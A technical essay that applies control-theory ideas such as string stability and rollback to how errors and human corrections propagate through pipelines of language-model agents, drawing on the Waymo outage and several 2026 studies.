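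Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon without causing notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above usual, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it.

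KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transportation authority, the SFCTA, both report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. The filing shows that this figure is the number of stops. Waymo had 829 vehicles operating in the area, so they averaged about two long stops each. Waymo also says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

The delays affected people with no connection to the cars. KQED reports that an emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's hotline for first responders. According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo vehicles hindered emergency services, and an ambulance lost 40 minutes.

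A short surge in requests can cause long delays. Suppose ten supervisors can each handle one request a minute, and six requests normally arrive per minute. If 15 arrive per minute for half an hour, 150 will be waiting by the end, and a new request will have to wait 15 minutes. Once demand returns to normal, the backlog shrinks by only four requests a minute, so clearing it takes nearly 40 more minutes.

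Cars waiting for help can also cause new requests. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that poor queue management can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. If every two stuck cars cause one more to get stuck and request help, the total number of requests doubles. If each stuck car causes at least one more, the number keeps growing until the operator intervenes or runs out of cars. The arithmetic is the same as for a gain above or below 1, but the disturbance spreads through blocked streets and a shared queue instead of along a line.

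Hiring for the average load doesn't protect against a surge in requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. That can be plenty when requests are unrelated, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars request help at once. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024), which studies cars that need supervision when they merge onto a highway, calculates how many supervisors could cover the busiest moment of the day and how many would achieve a chosen reliability over the long run. In an emergency, there may be too few people to cover even the peak. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) considers a scenario with 147,000 simultaneous requests and 19,072 remote drivers in the United States, or nearly eight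 requests per driver.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there need less confirmation. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals also triggers an alert. The SFCTA reports that the company has also created a form of triage. These changes shorten the queue, but people now check fewer of the cars' decisions.

How much that reduces safety depends on how good the checks are. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The office also asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in. All seven refused to answer, so outsiders can't tell how close these queues come to their limit on an ordinary day.

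## Do chains of language-model agents amplify disturbances as vehicles do?

Chains of language-model agents can pass an error along almost intact or shrink it. The evidence comes from errors that researchers planted in agents or found in their output, not from human overrides. The mathematics of vehicle platoons explains why one condition for predicting the spread of errors fails on the simplest kind of pipeline.

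### Matching a pipeline to a platoon

| Line of cars | Pipeline | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Error in speed or gap | Changed content, or late output | Content has no unit |
| Time gap | Spare time before a deadline, or a buffer of finished work | Spare time doesn't correct a wrong figure |
| Reaction delay | Time an agent takes to answer | An agent can wait for its input, but a moving car can't |
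| Lost radio message | Model call that fails or times out | An agent can usually try again |
| Leader's broadcast | Original brief, if every agent can read it | Agents can interpret the same brief differently |

Chains of agents resemble lines of vehicles most closely in timing. Suppose the newsletter's editor holds the revenue table for 40 minutes, and each of the three agents after it has 15 minutes to spare. The third agent then finishes 25 minutes late, the fourth 10 minutes late and the fifth on time. Spare time absorbs the delay much as a time gap between vehicles absorbs braking, although it removes a fixed amount at each handoff instead of a fixed share. Delays can also grow if an agent runs on a schedule. If the fourth agent runs only on the hour, getting its input five minutes late can make it wait almost an hour.

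Spare time alone does not correct wrong content. An agent that waits longer before using a wrong figure will still use it, unless someone corrects it in the meantime.

The original brief can keep agents on task but, like the leader's broadcast, it omits any change a person makes mid-chain. A mistake in shared input also reaches many agents at once. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in either the shared input or a single agent's input. They tested six multi-agent workflows with three Qwen models on questions that require combining several documents. Errors in the shared input lowered accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, while errors at one agent lowered it by only about 2 to 4 points.

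Part of this difference is because more agents received the error. Accuracy also doesn't measure some effects, since an error can change an answer that was already wrong. But an error planted at one agent doesn't always ruin the result.

*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys systems in which a language model sets goals or limits for a fast conventional controller. It extends the comparison with control engineering by treating a slow answer as a delay, a failed call as a lost message after which the controller keeps its last setting, and a hallucination as a disturbance of limited size.

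### Where the comparison breaks down

The assumption of limited size is hard to check for text because text has no common scale, so the same edit can grow by one measure and shrink by another. In the newsletter, the editor changes one of twelve revenue figures, or 8% of the table. Four of the twelve companies, or 33%, then change places in the ranking, which gives a gain of 4. Suppose one of those four moves three places and the other three move one place each. The twelve companies then move an average of half a place out of a possible 11, or 4.5%, so the gain measured by distance is about 0.55.

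The meaning of a change can also shift at each handoff. A growth rate of −2% may become "struggling" in the commentary and "avoid" in the headline. A search for "−2%" would then miss the headline, even though the headline depends on that figure.

Agents' responses aren't linear either. A revenue figure that is 1% too low may leave a company's ranking unchanged, while one that is 2% too low drops it below a competitor. A gain measured for small errors is therefore a poor guide to the gain for large ones, and multiplying the gains of successive agents can give the wrong gain for the whole chain. Most proofs about platoons also assume that every follower uses the same rule, while agents in a pipeline usually have different jobs.

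Many pipelines branch or loop instead of forming a line. In a loop, an agent may receive input that depends on its own earlier output, so one error can pass through it several times.

### How a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, avoid the problem of scale by following one false claim and asking whether each agent has adopted it. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states it, or if its conclusion would fail without it. Their model resembles models of how a disease spreads. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i holds the claim in round t:

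sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))·[1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β·sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The spread rate β is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on in a given round, and the recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The first term covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, and the second covers agents that newly adopt it.

While few agents hold the claim, the model is nearly linear. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's output and a 0 everywhere else. The claim then grows by a factor of about 1 − δ + βρ(A) per round, so it spreads if

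βρ(A) > δ.

Here ρ(A) is the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. It measures how strongly influence builds up as it circulates among the agents. ρ(A) is 4 when five agents all read one another, but 2 when four of them exchange messages only with the fifth.

Xie and colleagues fitted β and δ by giving one of five agents a random codeword and counting how many agents had repeated it after each of five rounds. They ran 20 trials per layout. The table shows their fitted values and ρ(A), which is calculated from the layouts.

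| Layout | β | δ | ρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central agent and four workers | 0.67 | 0 | 2 | 100% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |
| Chain with random links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0, or at least 1 | 82% |

These numbers measure copying more than belief, because a codeword has no meaning and agents have little reason to reject it. That may be why δ is close to zero everywhere. The fit starts all five agents at the same average probability, although the codeword begins with only one of them, so the β of 0.92 is only a rough guide to how often one agent in the chain passes the codeword to the next.

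In a more realistic test, the researchers put an outdated notice about a data source into the first agent's instructions. They used six frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with three or four agents in each system. In five of the frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end, even though some of the systems included a reviewer. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents had adopted it.

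How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks with a central agent, an error that started with that agent reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other.

The team also tested intervening at different steps. Stopping the error at step 2 left an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the contaminated work that agents produced before the intervention, so it was bound to rise with delay. It doesn't measure whether later agents used the correction.

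### A condition that misses one-way chains

The condition βρ(A) > δ fails to predict spread in a pure one-way chain, the simplest pipeline. Influence never returns to an agent it has already passed, so ρ(A) is 0 and the condition predicts no growth for any β. Yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in the layered layout of Xie and colleagues, which has no feedback links. LangChain and MetaGPT, two of the six frameworks, also pass information only forwards, and the outdated notice reached 89% and 100% of their agents, respectively.

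The condition fails because it describes the long run. In a one-way chain, once the first agent has dropped the claim, each later agent eventually drops it too. But before then, the claim can become more common from one agent to the next. Engineers defined string stability because a disturbance can likewise grow along a chain of vehicles even if it eventually dies out.

The model itself shows the gap. In a chain, agent i reads only agent i−1, so while the probabilities are small,

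sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ)·sᵢ(t) + β·sᵢ₋₁(t).

If the previous agent holds the claim with a steady probability sᵢ₋₁, agent i's probability sᵢ settles where adoption and recovery balance, at δ·sᵢ = β·sᵢ₋₁. The gain per agent is therefore β/δ, so the probability grows along the chain whenever β is larger than δ.

Suppose β is 0.3, δ is 0.2 and the first agent has a steady 2% chance of holding the claim. In the full model, the next four agents settle at 2.9%, 4.2%, 5.9% and 8.1%. The chance rises along the chain even though ρ(A) is 0, and in a long enough chain it levels off near 33% because agents that already hold the claim can't adopt it again.

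A condition designed for string stability avoids this mistake. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, study controllers based on neural networks in platoons, drone formations and small power grids. They prove that disturbances stay within a limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents if, for every agent, the gains from its own past state and from all its neighbours add up to less than 1. In the model of false claims, these gains are 1 − δ for the agent's own past and β for each agent it reads. The condition becomes

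β × (number of agents it reads) < δ.

For a one-way chain, the condition is β < δ, and the fitted values (β = 0.92, δ = 0.005) are far from meeting it. The condition correctly predicts that the claim can travel the whole length of the chain.

The stability condition in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) also fails to rule out amplification along a chain. The paper proves that errors stay bounded as they pass repeatedly between an agent's modules if the spectral radius ρ(B) is below 1, where the matrix B records how strongly each module's errors affect the others. A one-way chain always meets this condition, even if each module enlarges the error by 20%. With that amplification, the total error is finite in any given chain but grows without limit as the chain gets longer.

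The model also assumes that agents read one another's output over many rounds. If each agent runs only once, it has one chance to adopt the claim, so the probability that an agent holds the claim can only stay the same or fall along the chain. At a spread rate of 0.92, a claim would still be present after four handoffs 72% of the time and after twenty handoffs 19% of the time. In such a pipeline, a disturbance can grow only through the claim's consequences, as when one wrong figure changes four places in a ranking. Counting the agents that hold the original claim can miss this growth.

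### Filtering claims between agents

Xie and colleagues also built what they call a genealogy-based governance layer, a program that checks every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes on claims that follow from the record and returns claims that contradict it to the sender, along with the evidence. It either checks uncertain claims against outside evidence or forwards them with a warning, depending on how strict the user wants it to be.

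In tests with planted false claims, this kept the claim out of the final output in 89% of runs in the cheapest mode and 94% in the strictest. These are averages over three frameworks, and the lowest single result in the cheapest mode was 58%. The strictest mode used about 2.7 times as many tokens per successful run. When agents only reviewed their own work before sending it, they kept the claim out of the final output in 32% of runs.

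When the program detected false claims but did not hold them back or return them, prevention fell to 3%, about the same as with no protection.

With the program running, the condition βρ(A) > δ fails in the other direction. In a LangGraph team with a central agent, the cheapest mode lowered β from 0.42 to 0.07, and the share of agents with the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%. But the fitted δ was 0, so the condition still predicts that the claim will spread. The claim does spread, by about 12% a round, but this is too slow to matter in a short run, as with a disturbance among cars whose gain is just above 1. Xie and colleagues call the condition a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

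### When errors shrink

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, found that disturbances shrank instead. They ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 chains of three on ten topics, including photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent read the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. This resembles a platoon in which every car receives signals from the leader and all the cars ahead.

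The team split each answer into single claims and had a language model use a set of reference facts to score how poorly the evidence supported each claim, from 0 (full support) to 1 (no support). In chains of two agents, the average score fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a ratio of 0.84. In chains of three, it fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a ratio of 0.64, or about 0.80 per handoff.

The third agent's better score could partly reflect a more careful model rather than its place in the chain, because the published averages imply that the main experiment always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. In a separate test with different orders, GPT-5.3 scored better as the last agent (0.33 to 0.34) than as the first (about 0.42), which suggests that reading earlier answers does help.

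The ratio of last score to first mixes errors that an agent passed on with errors that it added, so it isn't quite a gain in the sense used for cars. An agent that ignored its input and wrote a good answer from scratch would appear to damp errors strongly, but it would also discard any correction.

Of the individual claims tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35%, deleted 11%, weakened the error in 19% and kept it in 21%. They made the error worse in 7% (8.9% at the first handoff and 5.6% at the second). In another 4%, they distorted or removed a claim that had been correct.

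The average error shrank, but some errors grew. A pipeline could remove most errors but enlarge one kind at every handoff, just as a platoon of vehicles can damp disturbances at most frequencies and amplify them at one.

The shrinkage came with a slight drop in factual accuracy in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest that agents remove valid detail along with unsupported claims.

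These results are consistent with those from the planted notice, because agents can check a claim about photosynthesis against what they know but can't tell that a plausible notice about a data source is out of date. They can't check many human overrides either. The third agent in the newsletter, for example, can't tell whether the editor's revenue figure is right, so it would probably use it either way. Whether a high spread rate is good therefore depends on whether the editor is right.

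### What control theory proves about language-model agents

Several papers from 2026 apply stability theory to language models more directly. Li and Duan (2026), in *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, come closest to multiplying gains along a chain, but their chain is the sequence of reasoning steps inside one model. They calculate an amplification factor as a product over the steps, and this factor can grow exponentially with the number of steps. They also prove that a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can learn a solution in which the factor shrinks. Their tests use graph problems and tasks that require tracking a changing state.

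*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) deals with errors that accumulate along a chain without growing. If each of d agents independently makes a mistake with probability V, and no later agent repairs it, the chain fails with probability 1 − (1 − V)ᵈ. At a 5% error rate, a chain of five agents fails 23% of the time and a chain of twenty fails 64% of the time. The assumption that no mistake is repaired is pessimistic, since later agents can partly compensate for earlier errors. But the formula shows that a longer chain can be less reliable even if no error grows.

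Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, shows how correction itself can cause instability. In his model, agents hold numerical beliefs, move towards their neighbours' beliefs and receive corrections based on how wrong they were some rounds earlier. Each correction removes a share of the old error. For beliefs that change slowly by themselves, this share must stay below

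2·sin(π / (4d + 2)),

where d is the delay in rounds. The limit is 1 for a delay of one round, 0.62 for two and 0.45 for three.

Suppose a belief has been 10 too high for several rounds and each correction subtracts 80% of the error from two rounds earlier. The first correction reduces the error to 2, but the next two still respond to the old error of 10 and push it to −6 and then −14. The error reaches −15.6 before swinging back to about +21.5, and the swings keep growing. Rothery's cars also became unstable because they responded strongly but late. An editor who keeps correcting current output based on old reports could have a similar effect.

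The proof requires agents to influence each other equally in both directions, so it doesn't cover one-way pipelines in general. The experiments with language models are inconclusive. In an exploratory analysis of numerical estimates, the estimates from five of six models varied more when corrections came later. A study with 400 factual questions didn't show whether delay made errors more or less variable, largely because the models often declined to answer.

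Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, prove that a system with one AI agent in its control loop settles if it has a large enough stability margin. Changes to the controller's settings, the goal or the workflow all use up part of that margin, as do delays and switches between controllers. Each switch can multiply the deviation, so the system needs time to recover before the next one.

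For example, suppose a deviation measure decays at a rate of 0.5 per second and each switch can double it. Switches must then be at least ln 2/0.5 = 1.4 seconds apart on average. If delays reduce the decay rate by 0.2, the minimum rises to ln 2/0.3 = 2.3 seconds. A takeover also switches controllers, so frequent takeovers could plausibly keep the deviation from decaying.

But the theorem covers only a single agent, and Eslami and Yu assume that language is unambiguous. They leave chains of agents and misunderstood instructions to future work. Du and Chan call their own stability argument "a design template, not a theorem" and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the central open problem. None of these papers proves that a pipeline of language-model agents is string stable.

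### A direct test for overrides

Researchers could measure the effect of an override without such a proof by running the same pipeline twice from the same saved state, once with an override at agent k and once without, and comparing the outputs of every later agent. Yu and colleagues use paired runs to study planted errors. They compare each agent's inputs across the two runs separately from its outputs, which shows whether the agent enlarged a difference or received one that was already large. They treat each call in a loop as a separate step, so the method also works for pipelines that aren't straight chains.

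A test of overrides would need a few additions:

1. Run the pipeline twice without any override. This shows how much the outputs differ by chance.
2. Add a sham override, in which a person holds the output for just as long but changes nothing. This separates the effect of the pause and restart from that of the new content.
3. Work out in advance what the correction should change, for example by calculating the new ranking with an ordinary program. Any other change counts as disturbance.
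4. Record delays, repeated calls and duplicate actions as well as content.
5. Repeat the test with small and large corrections, because the gain may depend on their size.
6. Repeat it with longer chains, and record the largest disturbance at any agent.

Suppose the agents take turns revising a report, and the changes required by the correction are excluded. At agent four, 10% of the statements differ between two runs without the override, and 16% differ between a run with it and a run without it. At agent five, the figures are 12% and 21%. The override accounts for roughly 6 percentage points at agent four and 9 at agent five, so the gain from one to the next is about 1.5. The subtraction is approximate because chance and the override can change the same statement.

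Longer chains are essential because slow growth is hard to detect in a short one. At a gain of 1.05 per handoff, a disturbance that starts at the first of five agents is only 1.2 times as large at the last, which is easy to mistake for chance. With twenty agents, it is 2.5 times as large. The pipeline behaves like a string-stable platoon, at least for the overrides tested, if the largest disturbance levels off rather than continuing to rise as the chain gets longer.

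However, adding agents usually changes the task. The cleanest solution is to give every agent the same job, such as revising a report, much as researchers add identical cars to a platoon. The results would be easier to interpret but less typical of real pipelines, so a full study would also need chains whose agents do different jobs.

The test seems practical. Yu and colleagues found that their estimates became much more stable by about 100 examples per agent. Running 100 tasks four times each on chains of 5, 10 and 20 agents takes at most 14,000 agent calls for each type of override.

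Measuring each agent separately and calculating how a long chain would respond can't replace testing the chain itself, because the calculations are too imprecise to detect a gain of 1.05. Yu and colleagues tried this approach for planted errors in their six workflows. Their predictions ranked the conditions well by how strongly the final output responded, with a correlation of about 0.84 between the predicted and measured order. But the predicted strength of the response was off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such calculations could still help to choose which pipelines to test first.

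## Does a correction reach the agents that depend on the corrected one?

A correction often doesn't reach the agents that depend on the corrected one. A language-model agent may read its input only once, so if a person corrects that input afterwards, the agent keeps using the old version unless something makes it read again. A car on adaptive cruise control, by contrast, keeps measuring the gap ahead, so it detects when the car ahead changes speed, even if it reacts late. An agent that does get the correction in time may still fail to pass it on.

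### An edit that comes too late

Suppose the newsletter's second agent finishes its revenue table at 9:00 and lists one company's revenue as $400 million, last year's figure, instead of $460 million. The third agent therefore computes growth of 0% instead of 15% and ranks the company seventh instead of fourth. The fourth agent starts its commentary at 9:10. By 9:15 it has written that the company's sales have stalled, saved a note saying so for the next issue, and emailed the company's press office to ask why. The fifth agent will send the newsletter at 9:30.

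At 9:15 the editor changes the table to $460 million. The third agent has already used the old figure and won't open the table again. The fourth has turned that figure into another claim, "sales have stalled". Nobody can unsend the email, and the saved note will carry the error into the next issue.

| What the editor does next | Ranking | Commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Seventh | Says sales have stalled |
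| Restarts only the fourth agent | Seventh | New wording, same mistake |
| Sends the new figure only to the fourth agent | Seventh | May give $460 million next to growth of 0% |
| Reruns the third agent, then the fourth | Fourth | Right, unless the fourth agent relies on its old note |

Whichever of these the editor chooses, the press office still has the email.

### Corrections that agents drop

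In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) tested a pipeline much like this one. A Researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns them into prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for consistency. Each agent sees only the previous agent's output. Across 140 questions, they planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output, most of them off by 15% to 40%.

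In the paper's example, a cost figure of $63.1 billion becomes $71.2 billion. The Analyst computes an 8.3% increase from the changed figure, the Writer attributes the increase to supply chain disruptions, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning as sound.

GPT-4o, which had no access to the right answers, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the Researcher's output, 60.4% in the Analyst's, 53.2% in the Writer's and 50.9% in the Reviewer's. Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewrite makes an error harder to detect. But in a later experiment without checks, 97% of the planted numbers were present at the start and only 61% at the end, so GPT-4o may have found fewer errors partly because fewer were left. Losing a planted number doesn't always remove its effect, because a conclusion based on it can remain.

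In the later experiment, the team ran the pipeline on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three ways. Each gate was a simple program that compared numbers with reference values, marked the wrong ones and gave the next agent the figures to use.

| Checks | Errors still in the final report | Errors corrected | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 26.6% | 18.6% |
| At the end only | 58.4% | 26.3% | 20.0% |
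| A gate at every handoff | 16.2% | 54.0% | 68.6% |

Gates were much more reliable at removing wrong numbers than at supplying the right ones. Of the 266 errors they caught, 87 (33%) left a gap in the report because the wrong value was removed but the right one never replaced it. These gaps seem to be the main reason that reports from the gated pipeline scored lower for quality than those from the end check (3.93 out of 5, compared with 4.44). The scorer judged only internal consistency, not accuracy.

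Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's input instead of attaching a note about it. An editor does this by typing the new figure into the table before the next agent reads the table.

The results also suggest that one correction may not be enough. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% of the wrong numbers still appeared in the Analyst's output, compared with 92.2% without gates. The share fell steeply only after the second gate, to 24.6% in the Writer's output. The 70.2% figure may be too high, because an Analyst output saying that a number had changed from $71.2 billion to $63.1 billion might still count as using the old number.

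### How far to trust the gate results

The comparison between gates and the end check isn't a fair test of timing, because the end check could detect errors but no agent ran after it to correct them. However many errors it found, the error survival rate was bound to be close to the rate with no checks. In the first experiment, a similar number-matching program flagged 67.1% of the errors at the last stage, so an end check that could send the report back for correction might have done far better than 58.4%.

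The experiment also favours the first gate because the team always planted errors just before it, while they were still plain numbers. The two later gates together caught only another 1.5% of the errors, but a mistake by the Analyst would reach the second gate first, and one by the Writer would reach only the third.

The gates weren't human either. They used reference values that an editor may not have, and the three gates together added less than a second. The pipeline also waited at each gate, so no agent started on an output before the gate had checked it. In the 87 failures, then, an agent dropped a correction that had arrived on time. The newsletter's editor has that problem too, and also makes corrections late. Newer models may carry corrections forward more reliably, though, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are old by now.

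### Agents that hear about a change mid-task

The editor could also send the correction straight to the fourth agent while it is writing. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of interruption with six models and 165 tasks on websites such as map services and online shops. Partway through each task, the model received a message that added to the request, changed it or withdrew part of it.

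In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added that the trip would start from a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the old starting point stayed in the map's form, so the agent reported times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, the agent changed the starting point and recalculated the route before answering.

Most models completed almost no tasks when they didn't see the message that changed the request. With the message, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed just over half of the tasks within about 15 more actions. The failures may not all be lost corrections, because some tasks may have been too hard for the agent anyway. The comparison runs can't be used to tell these failures apart, since the agents in them never got the message. Most successes came within ten actions of the message, and agents that hadn't adapted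 by then rarely did later.

A correction can also arrive while a model is still reasoning. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests such cases and notes that the standard response is to abort and start again, which wastes work and loses context. According to Zou and colleagues, that study found that performance dropped severely when users interrupted.

### Old conclusions in memory

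Memory makes corrections harder because several saved conclusions may depend on one fact. *KEEPER* (2026) describes an agent that had noted it was in a bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance. The agent then observed a kitchen and an empty pot. Its next notes had the right room but kept the false claim about the pot, and later notes had the wrong room again.

*STALE* (2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicts with a stored memory. Models that identified a memory as outdated didn't always act on the new information. Changes that should also have invalidated other memories were especially hard to handle.

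Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, measured the harm from leaving outdated conclusions in an assistant's memory. Their simulated supply-chain assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, and saved conclusions it drew from them before the team corrected the wrong facts. The assistant answered 90.7% of the affected questions correctly when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory next to the corrected fact, and 99.6% when the team removed that conclusion.

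Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. A supplier that needed either a licence or a guarantor, and had both, would still qualify if its licence turned out to be invalid.

A system needs a record of what each conclusion depends on to find the ones that need repair. Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the facts that materially supported each conclusion. In the longest chains, following the recorded links reached only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but at least 95% of those that were now wrong. The same number of links chosen at random reached about two-thirds of the wrong ones. The selective record works because it nearly always includes enough facts to guarantee the conclusion by themselves. As long as those facts remain true, changes to the others can't overturn it.

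This shortcut suits yes-or-no rules whose conclusions have more than one source of support. In a second test, each answer depended on a chain of lookups, and nearly everything derived from a changed fact needed repair. The newsletter is closer to the second test, because every growth rate depends on its revenue figure.

Overwriting the old value can also lose useful information. In an example from *PACMI* (2026), a system replaced a user's home city, Berlin, with Singapore, and could then no longer answer where the user had lived before. The newsletter's editor should likewise keep the $400 million figure on record, marked as replaced, because it helps identify work that relied on it.

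### Undoing work that others have used

Database designers have long dealt with the same problem. UNSW's *Schedule Properties*, a set of lecture notes, describes a chain of three transactions (groups of operations that a database carries out as a unit). The first transaction writes a value, the second reads it and writes another, and the third reads that one. If the first fails, the database has to undo all three, which is called a cascading rollback, even though the third never used the original value.

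The University of Washington's *Avoiding Cascading Aborts* recommends that transactions read only data that other transactions have committed, or made final, which prevents cascades. In the newsletter example, the third agent would wait until the editor had approved the table. This makes the process slower because fewer steps can run at the same time.

In a one-way pipeline, a rollback spreads only to later agents, but when agents also send messages back, it can spread all the way to the start. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, recount that their group's 1975 paper introduced this problem as the domino effect.

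Suppose a writing agent sends drafts to a checking agent at 9:05, 9:25 and 9:45, and the checker sends comments back at 9:15 and 9:35. The writer saves its state at 9:20 and 9:40, and the checker at 9:10 and 9:30. At 9:50 a person finds a mistake and returns the writer to its 9:40 state.

Returning the writer to its 9:40 state cancels the 9:45 draft, so the checker has to go back to 9:30. That cancels the checker's 9:35 comments, which the writer's 9:40 state already includes, so the writer has to go back to 9:20. That cancels the 9:25 draft, so the checker goes back to 9:10. This continues until both agents have lost everything. Something similar could happen in workflows that contain loops, which make up nearly a fifth of the public workflows that Tang and colleagues analysed.

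Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues describe several remedies in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. One is to coordinate the saved states so that none records receiving a message that the sender's saved state doesn't record sending. Another is to log every message and other unpredictable event so that a crashed process can replay them and return to its state before the crash. Replay is less useful after a correction, because agents that used the old figure have to produce new output, and a faithful replay would reproduce the error.

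Rollback also can't undo outputs that have left the system. As Elnozahy and colleagues point out, a printer can't unprint a character and a cash machine can't take back money it has paid out. A system should therefore make sure it can recover the state behind an output before releasing that output. This protects against crashes, but it doesn't help with errors found after release, such as a wrong figure that an editor may find long after the newsletter has gone out.

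### Compensating for what can't be undone

For actions that others have already seen or used, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed compensation. They split a long job into steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and pair each step with a compensating step, C. If the job has to stop after step j, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

so the system compensates for the latest step first.

Compensation undoes the effect of a step without restoring the exact earlier state. To cancel a seat on a flight, the system subtracts one from the current number of reservations rather than restoring the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Likewise, if the newsletter's editor restored an old copy of the table to remove one error, he might also remove a colleague's correction.

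In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language-model agents. Their program, RAC, logs every action an agent takes through a tool, such as booking a flight, and looks for the action that reverses it. If a task fails and neither a retry nor an alternative works, RAC undoes the logged actions, starting with those that depend on others.

In one test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it had to cancel the other two. With RAC, it succeeded in two of three runs. An earlier system, SagaLLM, which uses a language model to plan in advance how to undo actions, succeeded in one, and an ordinary agent in none. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every system failed all three runs. Three runs are too few to rank the systems, but they show that even a simple cancellation can go wrong.

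Compensation can itself cause disruption. In another test, with permanently broken machines, the team removed SagaLLM's limits on planning and computing. SagaLLM made 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it gave up. The team had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so the original might have behaved differently.

RAC has a riskier weakness when corrections come late. If it can't find an action that reverses a step, it treats that step as having no side effects, and it could do this with the email to the press office. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes a more cautious approach that classifies actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and requires explicit permission for those that can't be compensated.

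*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. It recommends linking every outside action to the records that justified it. The editor could then trace the wrong revenue figure to the email that resulted from it.

### What to do about a late correction

These methods suggest a procedure for the newsletter's editor at 9:15:

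1. Mark everything derived from the old figure: the ranking, the commentary, the saved note, the email and the newsletter waiting to go out.
2. Stop the fourth agent and hold the 9:30 mailing.
3. Withdraw the note, then rerun the third agent and the fourth, in that order. Check that the new ranking and commentary actually use $460 million.
4. Write to the press office to withdraw the question.

The marking depends on records made before anyone knew about the error. Kaffes, in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong*, recommends tracking what changed, when, which agent changed it and who relied on it next. Xie and colleagues built a governance layer that keeps a similar record for individual claims.

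If tracing the dependencies takes time, the editor should hold the mailing first. *Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes RETIRE, a system for running language models that follows this order. When a task changes, RETIRE withdraws the old run's permission to publish anything before it works out which finished parts the new run can reuse.

*REVISE* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates most of the procedure. The program records what each step reads. When a correction arrives, it cancels affected steps that are running, holds back those that haven't started and reruns those that have finished. Unaffected steps carry on or keep their results. Before releasing any result, the program checks again for newer changes, so it would catch a second edit by the editor at 9:20, while the ranking was still running.

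In 15,939 test runs, the result always matched what a complete restart with the latest information would have produced, so no step kept using outdated input. The new text could still be wrong, since an agent can leave out a figure it has just read.

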